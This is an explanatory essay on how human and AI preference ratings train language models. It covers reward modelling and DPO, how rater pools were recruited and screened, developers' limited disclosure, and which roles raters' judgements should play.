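# Who supplies preference ratings for AI training, and whose kinds of reasons count

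## How preference ratings train a language model

A developer first trains a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pre-training, produces a program that continues text and imitates documents of every kind, good and bad. Post-training turns that program into an assistant. Traditionally, developers have done much of this by showing people several answers to the same question, recording which one they prefer, and adjusting the model so that it writes more answers of that kind.

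A preference rating is a recorded judgement, usually that one answer is better than another. Researchers call the people who make these judgements annotators, labelers or crowdworkers; "rater" here means any of them. Preference fine-tuning adjusts a model using many such ratings. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers first developed on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied to text.

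Developers ask for comparisons because nobody knows how to write a formula for what makes an answer good, but people can still tell a better answer from a worse one. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that comparing answers is far easier than writing a good one from scratch.

### From a rater's choice to a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for training on preference ratings in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that about 40 contractors helped to train. The contractors first wrote answers to some of the prompts (the text a user types), and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Raters then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team split every ranking into pairs, so a ranking of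 four answers gave six comparisons and a ranking of nine gave 36.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks whether to tell a new employer about their epilepsy. Answer A advises waiting until the contract is signed, and answer B advises raising it at the interview. A rater reads both and picks A.

When several raters judge the same pair, someone has to decide how to combine their choices. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, treats this aggregation as a separate step between rating and training. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had at least three of their 16 experts judge every pair of research reports and kept the majority's choice. A table in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists preference datasets whose labels come from a single person, a majority of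 several people, upvote counts, or people and AI working together. These differences are no longer visible once a dataset is in the form of pairs.

Raters cannot judge every answer a model writes during training, so the developer trains a stand-in for them. This is the reward model: a language model altered so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Its training usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparison. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of the two answers. Then

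P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap brings the probability closer to 1. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices in the data as closely as possible.

If 100 raters compare the two answers about epilepsy and 70 choose A, the best-fitting gap between the answers' scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, because sigmoid(0.85) is about 0.7. The 30 votes for B limit that gap; without them, the best-fitting gap would have no upper limit. Taking a majority vote before training would reduce the 100 choices to one row, "A chosen, B rejected", which doesn't record the 30 votes for B. A 51–49 split or a unanimous panel would produce the same row. Coyne describes this as a choice between giving the reward model a binary measure and giving it a scalar one, such as the percentage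 who said yes.

The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. A high score means that an answer beats its likely rivals, but it may still be a bad answer. Lambert notes that a model can learn from a pair even when both answers are wrong, if the rater correctly picked the less bad one.

### From scores to behaviour

In the last step, the language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no human ratings at this stage. The reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to the text it was trained on, so developers add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus β times the drift, where β is a number the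 developer sets. After this training, raters preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO for short, starts from a known result. For any given reward, the language model that best trades reward against drift gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Solve that equation for r, and the reward of an answer turns out to be β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Answers A and B share a prompt, so the extra term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is a formula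 for the raters' choices that contains only the language model's own probabilities, before and after training:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β ln[new(A)/old(A)] − β ln[new(B)/old(B)]).

With direct preference optimization (DPO), the developer can fit the language model to the pairs directly. Training on each pair raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the model currently has the order wrong. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on sentiment, summaries and dialogue. DPO needs the same comparisons from raters and relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

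Under either method, a minority preference can affect the scores and still almost disappear from what the model writes. If seven in ten raters prefer answer A to answer B, the gap in scores is ln(0.7/0.3). With β at 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of A against B by (0.7/0.3)^10, or roughly 4,800. If the old model wrote the two answers equally often, the ideal new one would write A about 4,800 times for every B. Its output would match the seven-to-three vote only with β at 1. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the direction of the effect is clear enough.

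### When the rater is an AI

A developer can also have another language model compare the responses, often using written principles or a rubric (a list of criteria). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls its principles a constitution, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) classes the company's method as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In such methods, people contribute earlier in the process, by choosing the principles and supplying the data that makes the AI rater capable of judging. Rafailov and colleagues describe the rating model as one that has itself been fine-tuned with human feedback and works from a rubric.

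In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, 16 experts compared pairs of reports for more than 5,000 research questions. The team used those choices to train a model that writes a rubric for any new question, rewarding the model when its rubric ranked the experts' preferred report higher. Another model then used the rubrics to give new reports their training scores, so the experts' preferences influenced training even on questions they had never read.

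Some AI ratings involve less human judgement. In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), several strong language models voted on which of two stories was better, and the final training of a reward model for fiction used only the pairs on which agreement was high.

### How much of the work people still do

AI raters are attractive largely because they are cheap. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a preference example for the task of giving helpful answers at about $1.30 from humans and about one cent from AI. To make the AI data, one open model wrote the conversations and another judged each pair of answers 32 times, with their order shuffled. At every budget where the team tried both, up to $1,000, the AI data did at least as well as the human data. Human data caught up on helpfulness only at $13,000, and then for only two of the three models tested. On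 summaries it never caught up. The trained models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and an AI judge evaluated them. The human price is an estimate from figures published in 2022, but at a ratio of roughly 130 to 1, AI data would still be much cheaper if that estimate were well off.

In a text updated in 2026, Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that many teams new to RLHF leave out human data because collecting it is so laborious. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* states that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and reveal little about how they do it.

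Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, write in *Who's in Charge?* that post-training now goes well beyond human feedback, often using synthetic data generated from constitutions and specifications, but that human feedback keeps "a central role". Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the document that accompanies their release, describes post-training as aiming at the values in the constitution. It also mentions workers, engaged through data-work platforms, who help improve the models through "preference selection". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), written for Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the material used in reinforcement learning and says that chats users rate with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button may also be used in training. Neither the system card nor the summary says what proportion of training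 uses preference data.

Frontier developers still use human ratings, which also underlie many of the AI ratings that have displaced them. But raters' habits are one influence among several on how a current model behaves, and the size of that influence is unknown.

### What the record keeps

The standard record of a preference rating contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The training formulas of Ouyang and colleagues and of Rafailov and colleagues use only these three items. The record usually omits several things that were present when the rater chose.

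- **Who chose.** Neither formula has a symbol for the rater. A company may keep names and demographic details in another file, but the training does not use them.
- **Why.** An early Anthropic rating screen, which Lambert reproduces, let raters add notes on the conversation. A formula built on chosen and rejected answers has no place to put them.
- **How strongly.** Raters on the same project marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from much better to much worse. The team reduced the scale to a binary signal before training the reward model.

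Some researchers, however, train on written comments or on marks attached to single words, which makes the collection process more complicated.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think the missing "why" matters most. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a preference alone captures little of what someone cares about. Their argument is philosophical and leaves open how much losing the reasons harms a trained model, but the epilepsy example shows how the loss could happen. Three raters can pick answer A for different reasons and produce identical rows in the dataset. One picks it because they once told an employer about their own epilepsy and lost the job. Another knows employment law and could set out the case for waiting in numbered premises. A third likes A because it is shorter.

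All three reasons have had some influence, since each produced a choice and the choices train the model. But the reward model receives only the texts and the choices, so it must learn some difference between A and B that also accounts for thousands of other choices. If brevity fits those choices best, the fine-tuned model will write shorter answers, and the choice made because of the lost job will have helped train it to do so.

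Who supplies the ratings is therefore a separate question from which kinds of reasons can affect the result. A developer could recruit a hundred raters with epilepsy and still store three fields per choice. Their experience would then reach the model only as preferences for one text over another. Or the developer could keep its current raters, ask them to explain their choices, and train on the explanations, which would let new kinds of reasons affect the result.

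## Who is recruited to rate

Most of what the public knows about the people who rate answers for large AI companies comes from a few early papers, especially OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT and Anthropic's paper on an assistant it trained before releasing Claude, both from the spring of 2022. Both companies hired raters through online marketplaces. OpenAI chose them partly for agreeing with its researchers, and Anthropic chose them mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model.

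### OpenAI tests for agreement

Ouyang and colleagues found their raters on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and through Scale AI, a firm that supplies people for data work. They wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and who could spot harmful answers. Candidates took a test in four parts:

- flagging prompts and answers that might cause strong negative feelings, which the team compared with the researchers' own flags;
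- ranking several answers to the same prompt, which the team compared with the researchers' rankings;
- writing answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7;
- naming the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The team wanted raters who could together recognise offence in many cultures. For legal reasons it couldn't hire by demographic category, so in the last part it asked candidates what kinds of offence they could recognise. It set rough cutoffs of 75% agreement on flags and rankings and a score of 6 for the writing, then used its judgement to make the final choice.

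About 40 people joined, and 19 of them answered an anonymous survey. Of those, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest came from seven other countries, including Albania and Zimbabwe. More than half gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, a larger share than the nationalities suggest. The table of results has no row for South Asians, which would explain the mismatch. About half the team didn't answer, so these figures give only a rough picture of the whole group.

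The work was almost entirely in English. Raters were told to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for, though some used a translation service to judge simple requests in other languages. To save money, the team had only one rater judge most comparisons, so usually no second rater could correct a mistake or reveal a disagreement. Where the team measured agreement, raters matched each other about 73% of the time.

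The team also checked whether its raters had unusual tastes. It hired more people from the same suppliers, without a screening test, and kept their ratings out of the training data. These raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more than the screened raters did, and also greatly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. In another check, the team divided its raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and used them to predict those of the fifth. The predictions were 70% accurate, compared with 72% for raters whose choices had been in the training data. One set of people from Upwork and Scale AI could therefore stand in for another fairly well. Neither check included people who never look for work there, and Ouyang and colleagues write that their group is "clearly not representative" of everyone who will use the models or be affected by them.

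### Anthropic reads the conversations

Bai and colleagues (2022) used a looser method in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They invited workers from Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who lived in the United States and held the site's "Masters" qualification. They had also tried MTurk's general and international workforce, but spot checks suggested that the data was considerably worse. They did not study the difference systematically, so they relied on informal impressions to decide which country's residents the model would learn from.

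These raters also wrote the questions. They chatted with the model about anything they liked and picked the better of two replies at each turn. About 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues read those people's dialogues for sophistication and variety, and put the people who did well on a list of "select" workers, with a Slack channel for discussing difficult cases. They banned a small number of workers whose data was very poor. They judged workers by their dialogues because they conjectured that people who write well and start interesting discussions probably judge answers well too.

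Pay also shaped the pool. The team hired some select workers on Upwork and paid them by the hour. It paid those on MTurk per task, which gave them a reason to work fast. The two groups were similar in size, but the MTurk group usually supplied 80–85% of a week's comparisons. Workers who submit more ratings supply more of the training data, so a fast worker has more influence on the model than a slow one.

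The team did not filter raters by agreement. When it measured agreement afterwards, raters and researchers matched about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It also tried having raters review each other's conversations. Raters who often brought up difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because choosing between two replies is harder on those topics, so a strict agreement filter would have put them at a disadvantage.

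Both teams published survey results, which allow a rough comparison:

| | OpenAI (19 people) | Anthropic, general workers (115) | Anthropic, select workers (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| 55 or older | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| Black | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| University or college degree | 89% | 64% | 71% |

Anthropic's general workers came from MTurk and mostly did red-teaming (trying to make the model misbehave). Nobody in the select group was over 54, and 18% had no degree, compared with 35% of the general workers. Choosing people for their writing may partly explain these differences, but so may recruiting some of them through Upwork, and 28 people are too few to separate the two effects.

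### What a 75% cutoff removes

There are good reasons to test raters. Some click at random to collect the fee, and others misread the instructions. Anthropic's team told its raters that "lying isn't helpful", but they still often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Random clicking also makes the reward model learn a weaker version of attentive raters' preferences. Suppose seven in ten attentive raters prefer answer A to answer B, and a fifth of all ratings come from people clicking at random. Then only 66% of ratings will favor A, and the gap between the two answers' scores will shrink from 0.85 to 0.66.

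But an overall agreement score can't distinguish a careless rater from a dissenting one. In an invented test of 40 comparisons, the researchers have already chosen the better answer in each. In 28 comparisons, one answer is plainly clearer or more accurate. The other 12 depend on values, such as how blunt to be with a grieving person or how far an adult should defer to their parents. Of 100 candidates, 80 share the researchers' outlook and 20 hold the opposite view on the value questions. All are attentive, but each makes a mistake on about one question in ten. The table also includes someone who clicks at random.

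| Candidate | Agreement on 28 plain questions | Agreement on 12 value questions | Expected total | Chance of reaching 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the researchers' outlook | 90% | 90% | 90% | over 99% |
| Dissents on values | 90% | 10% | 66% | about 4% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | about 0.1% |

The cutoff screens out the random clicker as intended, but it also removes about 19 of the 20 dissenters, who are just as careful as everyone else. Their share of the pool falls from one in five to about one in eighty. The share of candidates' choices on a value question that match the researchers' choice would rise from 74% to 89%. The reward model would then learn a score gap of about 2.1 instead of 1.05, and the dataset would not show that anyone had been turned away.

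A cutoff removes more dissenters when a larger share of the test's questions depends on values. If that share is c, a dissenter's expected agreement in this example is 0.9 − 0.8c, which drops below 75% once c passes about 19%. With only four value questions in 40, nearly all the dissenters would pass.

OpenAI's screening test for raters leaned towards contested material, since one of its two agreement measures was about what counts as sensitive. But only about 7% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model involved sensitive content, so a candidate who failed over such material also had no say in the other 93%. The cutoffs were soft, and it is unknown how many dissenters they excluded, if any.

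Seventy-five per cent is also a demanding standard. Ouyang and colleagues mention that researchers in earlier work on summaries agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The task was different, but at that rate a typical researcher marked against a colleague's answers would have fallen just short.

A team could keep more dissenters by applying the cutoff only to the plain questions. In the example, nearly all 20 would then pass, and a random clicker would still have less than a 1% chance of passing. But the team would have to know in advance which questions are contested, and researchers who all think alike may not notice which ones are.

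Whether dissent is a fault depends on what raters are meant to do. Coyne argues that testing people against the designers' answers makes sense if raters are meant to extend the designers' judgement to new cases. If they are meant to represent a population, high agreement is the wrong thing to look for, because people in a population disagree.

### Specialists for hire

Forty contractors can't produce as much data as developers later wanted. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) gives figures of 50,000 to 200,000 comparisons for early projects and millions for some later ones. Specialist firms now organise much of this work. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that the developer and the supplier agree on detailed instructions, and the supplier then delivers ratings in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. A small contract costs around $500,000. Developers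 expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones because of poor quality, so a second round of filtering follows recruitment.

Demand has also shifted toward professionals. According to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the industry began to worry that models trained on ratings sounded clever but weren't reliable enough to use. A computer can check whether code runs, but there is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what good work looks like. Much of their judgement therefore reaches the model through rubrics, and less through choices between two answers.

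The feature follows one such worker under the pseudonym Katya, a writer who had lost work to AI. She answered a LinkedIn advertisement for copywriting that paid $45 an hour or more, which led her to Mercor, a supplier whose past or present clients include OpenAI and Anthropic. An AI with a man's voice interviewed her about her CV. Mercor then required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

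On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria. Managers referred only to "the client" and never said whose model it was. The project stopped after two days, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. Mercor then offered her work grading real conversations between users and a chatbot on how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. The briefing began 45 minutes after she signed, on a Sunday evening.

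The process in this account still filters people, though nothing in it resembles OpenAI's agreement test. It suits people who are free at short notice, accept surveillance and can cope when the income stops without warning. A parent with small children or someone with a steady job would find it harder to stay. Many users in Katya's second project seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English, and she had to judge whether the chatbot's tone suited them. She is one worker, and other projects may run differently.

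Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. That averages about $133 per person per day. Some specialists can earn far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, and that platforms like Mercor also place doctors and engineers.

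Pay varies widely even within one field. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a running count by the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, compared median advertised rates on 4 December 2026 for work open to US residents. In law, medicine and finance, the median was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The category is broad, so the two firms may have wanted quite different people, and workers don't always earn the advertised rate.

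Well-paid raters aren't necessarily at the top of their professions. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the better-paid raters as a mix of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and artists, people with full-time jobs who work extra hours, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other work.

Hiring specialists makes sense when a question has a correct answer that few people know, since a layperson may well prefer a confident but wrong account of a drug interaction. The epilepsy question from the previous section is less straightforward. An employment lawyer can say whether an applicant has to disclose the condition, and a neurologist can say how likely a seizure at work is, but neither necessarily knows what happens in an office after someone discloses it. A person who lost a job that way does know, but the job board sorts its pay rates by kind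 of work, expert field and language, none of which covers having lived with an illness. Recruiters could advertise for such people, although a system built around credentials gives them little reason to.

Recruitment also depends on location. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that rating work has become concentrated in regions where people speak English well and wages are low, and that this may explain why reward models match some groups' preferences better than others'. The paper does not test that explanation.

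### Users who vote

Companies also collect judgements from people they never hired. ChatGPT has sometimes shown a user two answers and asked which is better, and many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. On Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from different models. These raters take no entrance test and need only enough language skill to use the product, and they include people who would never sign up with a data supplier. However, only users who bother to click have any influence, and heavy users get more chances to click.

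How much these votes shape models is unclear. Lambert writes that companies either train on the votes or only use them to compare their models, depending on the application. Anthropic says only that it may train on them.

### What developers disclose

Chalkidis read the public documentation for six families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. One of his ten questions was how the company hired, selected and prepared its raters. The early papers on GPT, Claude and Llama answered it in some detail. Later documents, up to those for GPT-5 and Claude 4 in 2025, say little or nothing:

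- For GPT-4 and its successors, he found no further information on hiring or selection.
- For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic states that "data work platforms" engage and manage the workers, whose tasks include choosing preferred answers.
- For Gemini, Google mentions considering diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in "certain" data projects, without making clear whether preference ratings are among them.
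- For Gemma and Qwen, he found nothing on the subject.

Outsiders can't say how many people rated answers for GPT-5 or Claude 4, where they lived, what test they took or how many failed it.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure, including the sources of new human-made data and the instructions given to data workers. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, and training data was among the most opaque topics. The fall may partly reflect new criteria and newly added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But most of the companies scored in both earlier years also lost points, with OpenAI down 14 and Meta down 29. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose a great deal if it wants to.

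Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. One obstacle he identifies is that suppliers' standard contracts often forbid buyers to release the data. Raters can't always provide the missing details either. Katya could describe her interview, hours and pay, but she never learned whose model she was training.

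## What raters are told to judge, and on whose behalf

Developers ask raters which answer is more helpful, or whether an answer is offensive, but usually don't say whose standard to apply. A rater could try to answer as the company would, report what most people think, or decide how the model ought to behave. Coyne calls these three roles extension, evidence and authority, and argues that each calls for different recruits, instructions, and ways of checking and combining ratings.

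Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. Designers can overrule a rating they disagree with, because the rater was only trying to predict what the designers would say.

When ratings are treated as evidence, raters know something the designers don't. It may be a plain fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a fact about people, such as whether a community finds a word insulting. Designers who ignore such ratings because they disagree with them lose information.

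When raters have authority, their decisions give the developer a reason to act even when it thinks they are mistaken. Coyne compares these raters to a "mini-legislature". Taking a rating job isn't enough to give someone this authority. Coyne thinks the raters must be a random or representative sample of the population, and that the company probably has to consent to them having this power.

### One question in three wordings

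Suppose a user asks for the lyrics to a rap song and the model's answer includes a slur. A developer could ask raters about it in three ways:

- Extension: "Does this answer break our policy on offensive language?"
- Evidence: "Would most people find this answer offensive?"
- Authority: "Is this answer so offensive that the model should be unable to give it?"

A rater could consistently say that an answer breaks the policy, that most people would object to it, and that the model should still be able to give it. Raters could take the question "Is this answer offensive?" as asking for any of these judgements, so a developer who asks it won't know which one they gave.

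Coyne draws out what each role means for the rest of the process, treating evidence about facts separately from evidence about a community's views:

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' own answers or with other raters' | A majority vote is usually enough |
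| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Compare raters with one another | A majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't use agreement as a test | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Don't use agreement as a test | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

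A majority vote suits factual questions because of Condorcet's jury theorem. If 11 raters judge a dose independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 92% of the time, and a larger group would do better. But if 30% of a community finds an answer offensive, the same arithmetic means that a majority of 11 randomly chosen members will call it inoffensive about 92% of the time. Adding more members only makes the result more likely to leave out the view of the 30%.

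The role also affects how much a rater's experience counts. One of the imagined raters in the epilepsy example had told an employer about the condition and lost the job. If raters serve as an extension of the designers, that experience matters only if the designers would have given it weight. If their ratings serve as evidence, the experience is a qualification, because this rater knows something about what can happen after disclosure. If raters have authority, this rater gets one vote, the same as someone who has never thought about epilepsy.

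### Representative pools and diverse pools

Coyne thinks that under extension, where raters are meant to reproduce the judgement of a few designers, critics are wrong to object, as they often do, that rater pools don't resemble the public. The pool may well resemble the designers, and a cross-section of humanity would be no better at predicting what the designers think. Anyone who dislikes the result should object to the designers having the final say, because a different pool with the same instructions would be aiming at the same answers.

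The pool of raters needs to be diverse to detect harms. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. Often only the people whom a decision would hurt can foresee how it would hurt them, and proportional sampling can easily miss them. A random pool of 40 people, about the size of OpenAI's, has a 67% chance of including nobody with a condition that affects one person in a hundred. A developer looking for harms would do better to recruit five such people on purpose. Coyne adds that excluding a group from judgements about facts may also wrong its members as people who know things.

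If raters have the authority to decide, those five recruits would be a problem. They would hold an eighth of the votes, more than 12 times their share of the population, and the pool's only claim to that authority is that it represents everyone. Coyne notes that small minorities may deserve more influence than their numbers give them, but that is an argument about fairness and doesn't follow from their usefulness in spotting harms. Proportion also matters when raters supply evidence about a community's views, as it does in an opinion poll.

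### When developers mix the roles

Evidence and authority are compatible. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get things right and partly because the court chose the jurors at random. Extension and authority are incompatible, because a company that picks raters for agreeing with it, and corrects them when they stray, removes the independence that authority requires. Extension and evidence usually conflict as well, because they require raters to meet different standards. Coyne allows an exception when the designers want only to follow the truth or the community's opinion, since raters who track it are then also doing what the designers want.

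Self-defeat is one of three ways Coyne says a confused process can fail. One part of the process works against another, as when a company recruits people to report community standards and then drops those who disagree with its staff. Coyne finds minor cases in both big projects of 2022. OpenAI chose raters for agreeing with its researchers, but it also asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitivities they could recognise, as though they might know things the researchers didn't. Anthropic mostly left raters to their own judgement, but kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases with them.

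Vague instructions cause fragmentation. Some raters guess at company policy, some report what they think is true and some say what they would like, and the dataset mixes their answers together. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's instruction to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whose idea of harm to use. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with the word "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater, comforting to another and practical to a third.

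Misattribution occurs when a company says it uses a different process from the one it actually runs. It might announce that experts or the public had decided how its model behaves when its own staff had kept control, which would seem to shift some of the blame for any harm. Anthropic's team came close to this when it wrote of the "wisdom of the crowd", because a small number of people had produced most of its data, though the team also published that fact.

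Coyne proposes rating each quality separately and choosing a role for each. Extension can be the role for tone, because a company has some right to decide how its product talks. Factual accuracy and offensiveness call for evidence, and whether a model should take a stand on a disputed political question calls for authority. Some developers already separate qualities to a degree. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that Anthropic collected its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Someone must still decide how much each quality counts in the final reward. Coyne replies that any single score already contains such a weighting, and that developers can ask whether extension, evidence or authority should determine the weighting too.

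### How well the early projects fit

Coyne bases these classifications mainly on how each team described its work. Labeling InstructGPT as extension has good support, since OpenAI's team wrote that it was aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". But the team also listed the preferences of the raters and of the customers whose prompts it used, and it declined to claim that any of these was the right source.

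The team's written instructions also covered borderline cases, where raters were to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. A rater who followed that advice would be consulting their own preferences, and only indirectly OpenAI's.

The charge of fragmentation is weaker than it looks, because the sentence Coyne quotes comes from several paragraphs of guidance that define each term and explain what to do when they conflict. All 19 raters who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions were clear, and 58% agreed strongly. But people can find an instruction clear and still read it differently, and these raters often disagreed with each other. The published guidance was for the final evaluations, in which truth and harmlessness usually came before helpfulness. For the training data, the team had told raters to put helpfulness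 first. This switch makes sense under extension, where the designers set the priorities and the raters follow them.

Coyne's exception may also justify OpenAI's question about cultural groups. If the researchers wanted to catch offence they would miss themselves, they were right to ask candidates what they could recognise. It made less sense to score the candidates against the researchers' own flags, which would leave out that same offence.

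Anthropic's raters are harder to describe as sources of evidence. Its team wanted to test training methods and let raters "interpret these concepts as they see fit". If each rater chooses their own meaning for "harmless", their ratings are evidence about many different things, and Condorcet's theorem no longer applies. The raters weren't exercising authority either, because they weren't selected as a representative sample. The team may not have chosen a role for them at all, which would support Coyne's wider complaint that developers rarely think about what that role should be.

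Two of Coyne's other labels are doubtful. Coyne classifies work by Glaese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind as "evidence" because raters judged whether answers broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". But applying a developer's rules is very close to Coyne's own example of an "extension" question, "Which best fits company policy?" Coyne classifies jury learning as "authority", but the model's builder chooses whose predicted votes count.

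### Detailed guidelines and personal views

Coyne calls for research on how much instructions change the way raters approach their task. Some relevant experiments already exist, mostly on related tasks such as labelling hate speech.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, divided them at random into three groups of 20, and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Every post had already split an earlier set of raters two to one. The groups differed only in their instructions:

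| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (with detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (with a one-sentence definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss's kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The people giving personal views had a kappa of 0.20, which implies that they would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance alone, so their 73.9% agreement is a poor result.

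Asking about "criteria" made no visible difference unless people also had detailed guidelines. With only a one-sentence definition, they seem to have relied on their own opinions. A developer that wants extension therefore probably can't get it just by putting the words "company policy" into a question. It has to write the policy down in detail and make sure that raters use it. Röttger and colleagues see a further advantage in written guidelines, because outsiders can read and dispute them. However, high agreement shows only that people applied the same standard, which could still be a bad one. The researchers had also picked posts that people disagreed about, so guidelines might make less difference on an ordinary mix of posts.

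Training raters can also help. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compared stretches of play in a grid-based game. Some of them were first taught to judge each stretch by how far it fell short of the best possible play. The researchers then used an algorithm built on the assumption that people judge this way. The rewards it learned from the trained group's choices led to near-perfect play more often than those it learned from people without that training. But the game had a correct standard to teach, and nobody has one for how blunt a model should be with a grieving person.

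### Judging a fact and judging a violation

If a school bans high-sugar meals, a developer could ask people which meals are high in sugar and let a computer apply the ban. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that this shortcut gives a different result from asking people whether a meal breaks the rule.

Researchers invented four sets of rules, covering clothes at an office or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments on an online forum. For each set, they collected 2,000 images or short texts. Twenty people who had not seen the rules judged whether each item had any of three features, and the researchers counted a yes on any feature as a violation. Another 20 people saw the rules, judged whether each item broke them and then ticked their reasons.

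People who saw the rule found fewer violations than people who judged features. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 63% of the meals that people disagreed about most. A significant difference remained even when the researchers told the people judging features the purpose of the judgement, for example that the clothes were for an office or school.

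Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone, but did not test this directly. Models they trained on the factual answers found too many violations, and switching to those answers reduced accuracy as much as discarding 50–95% of the training data.

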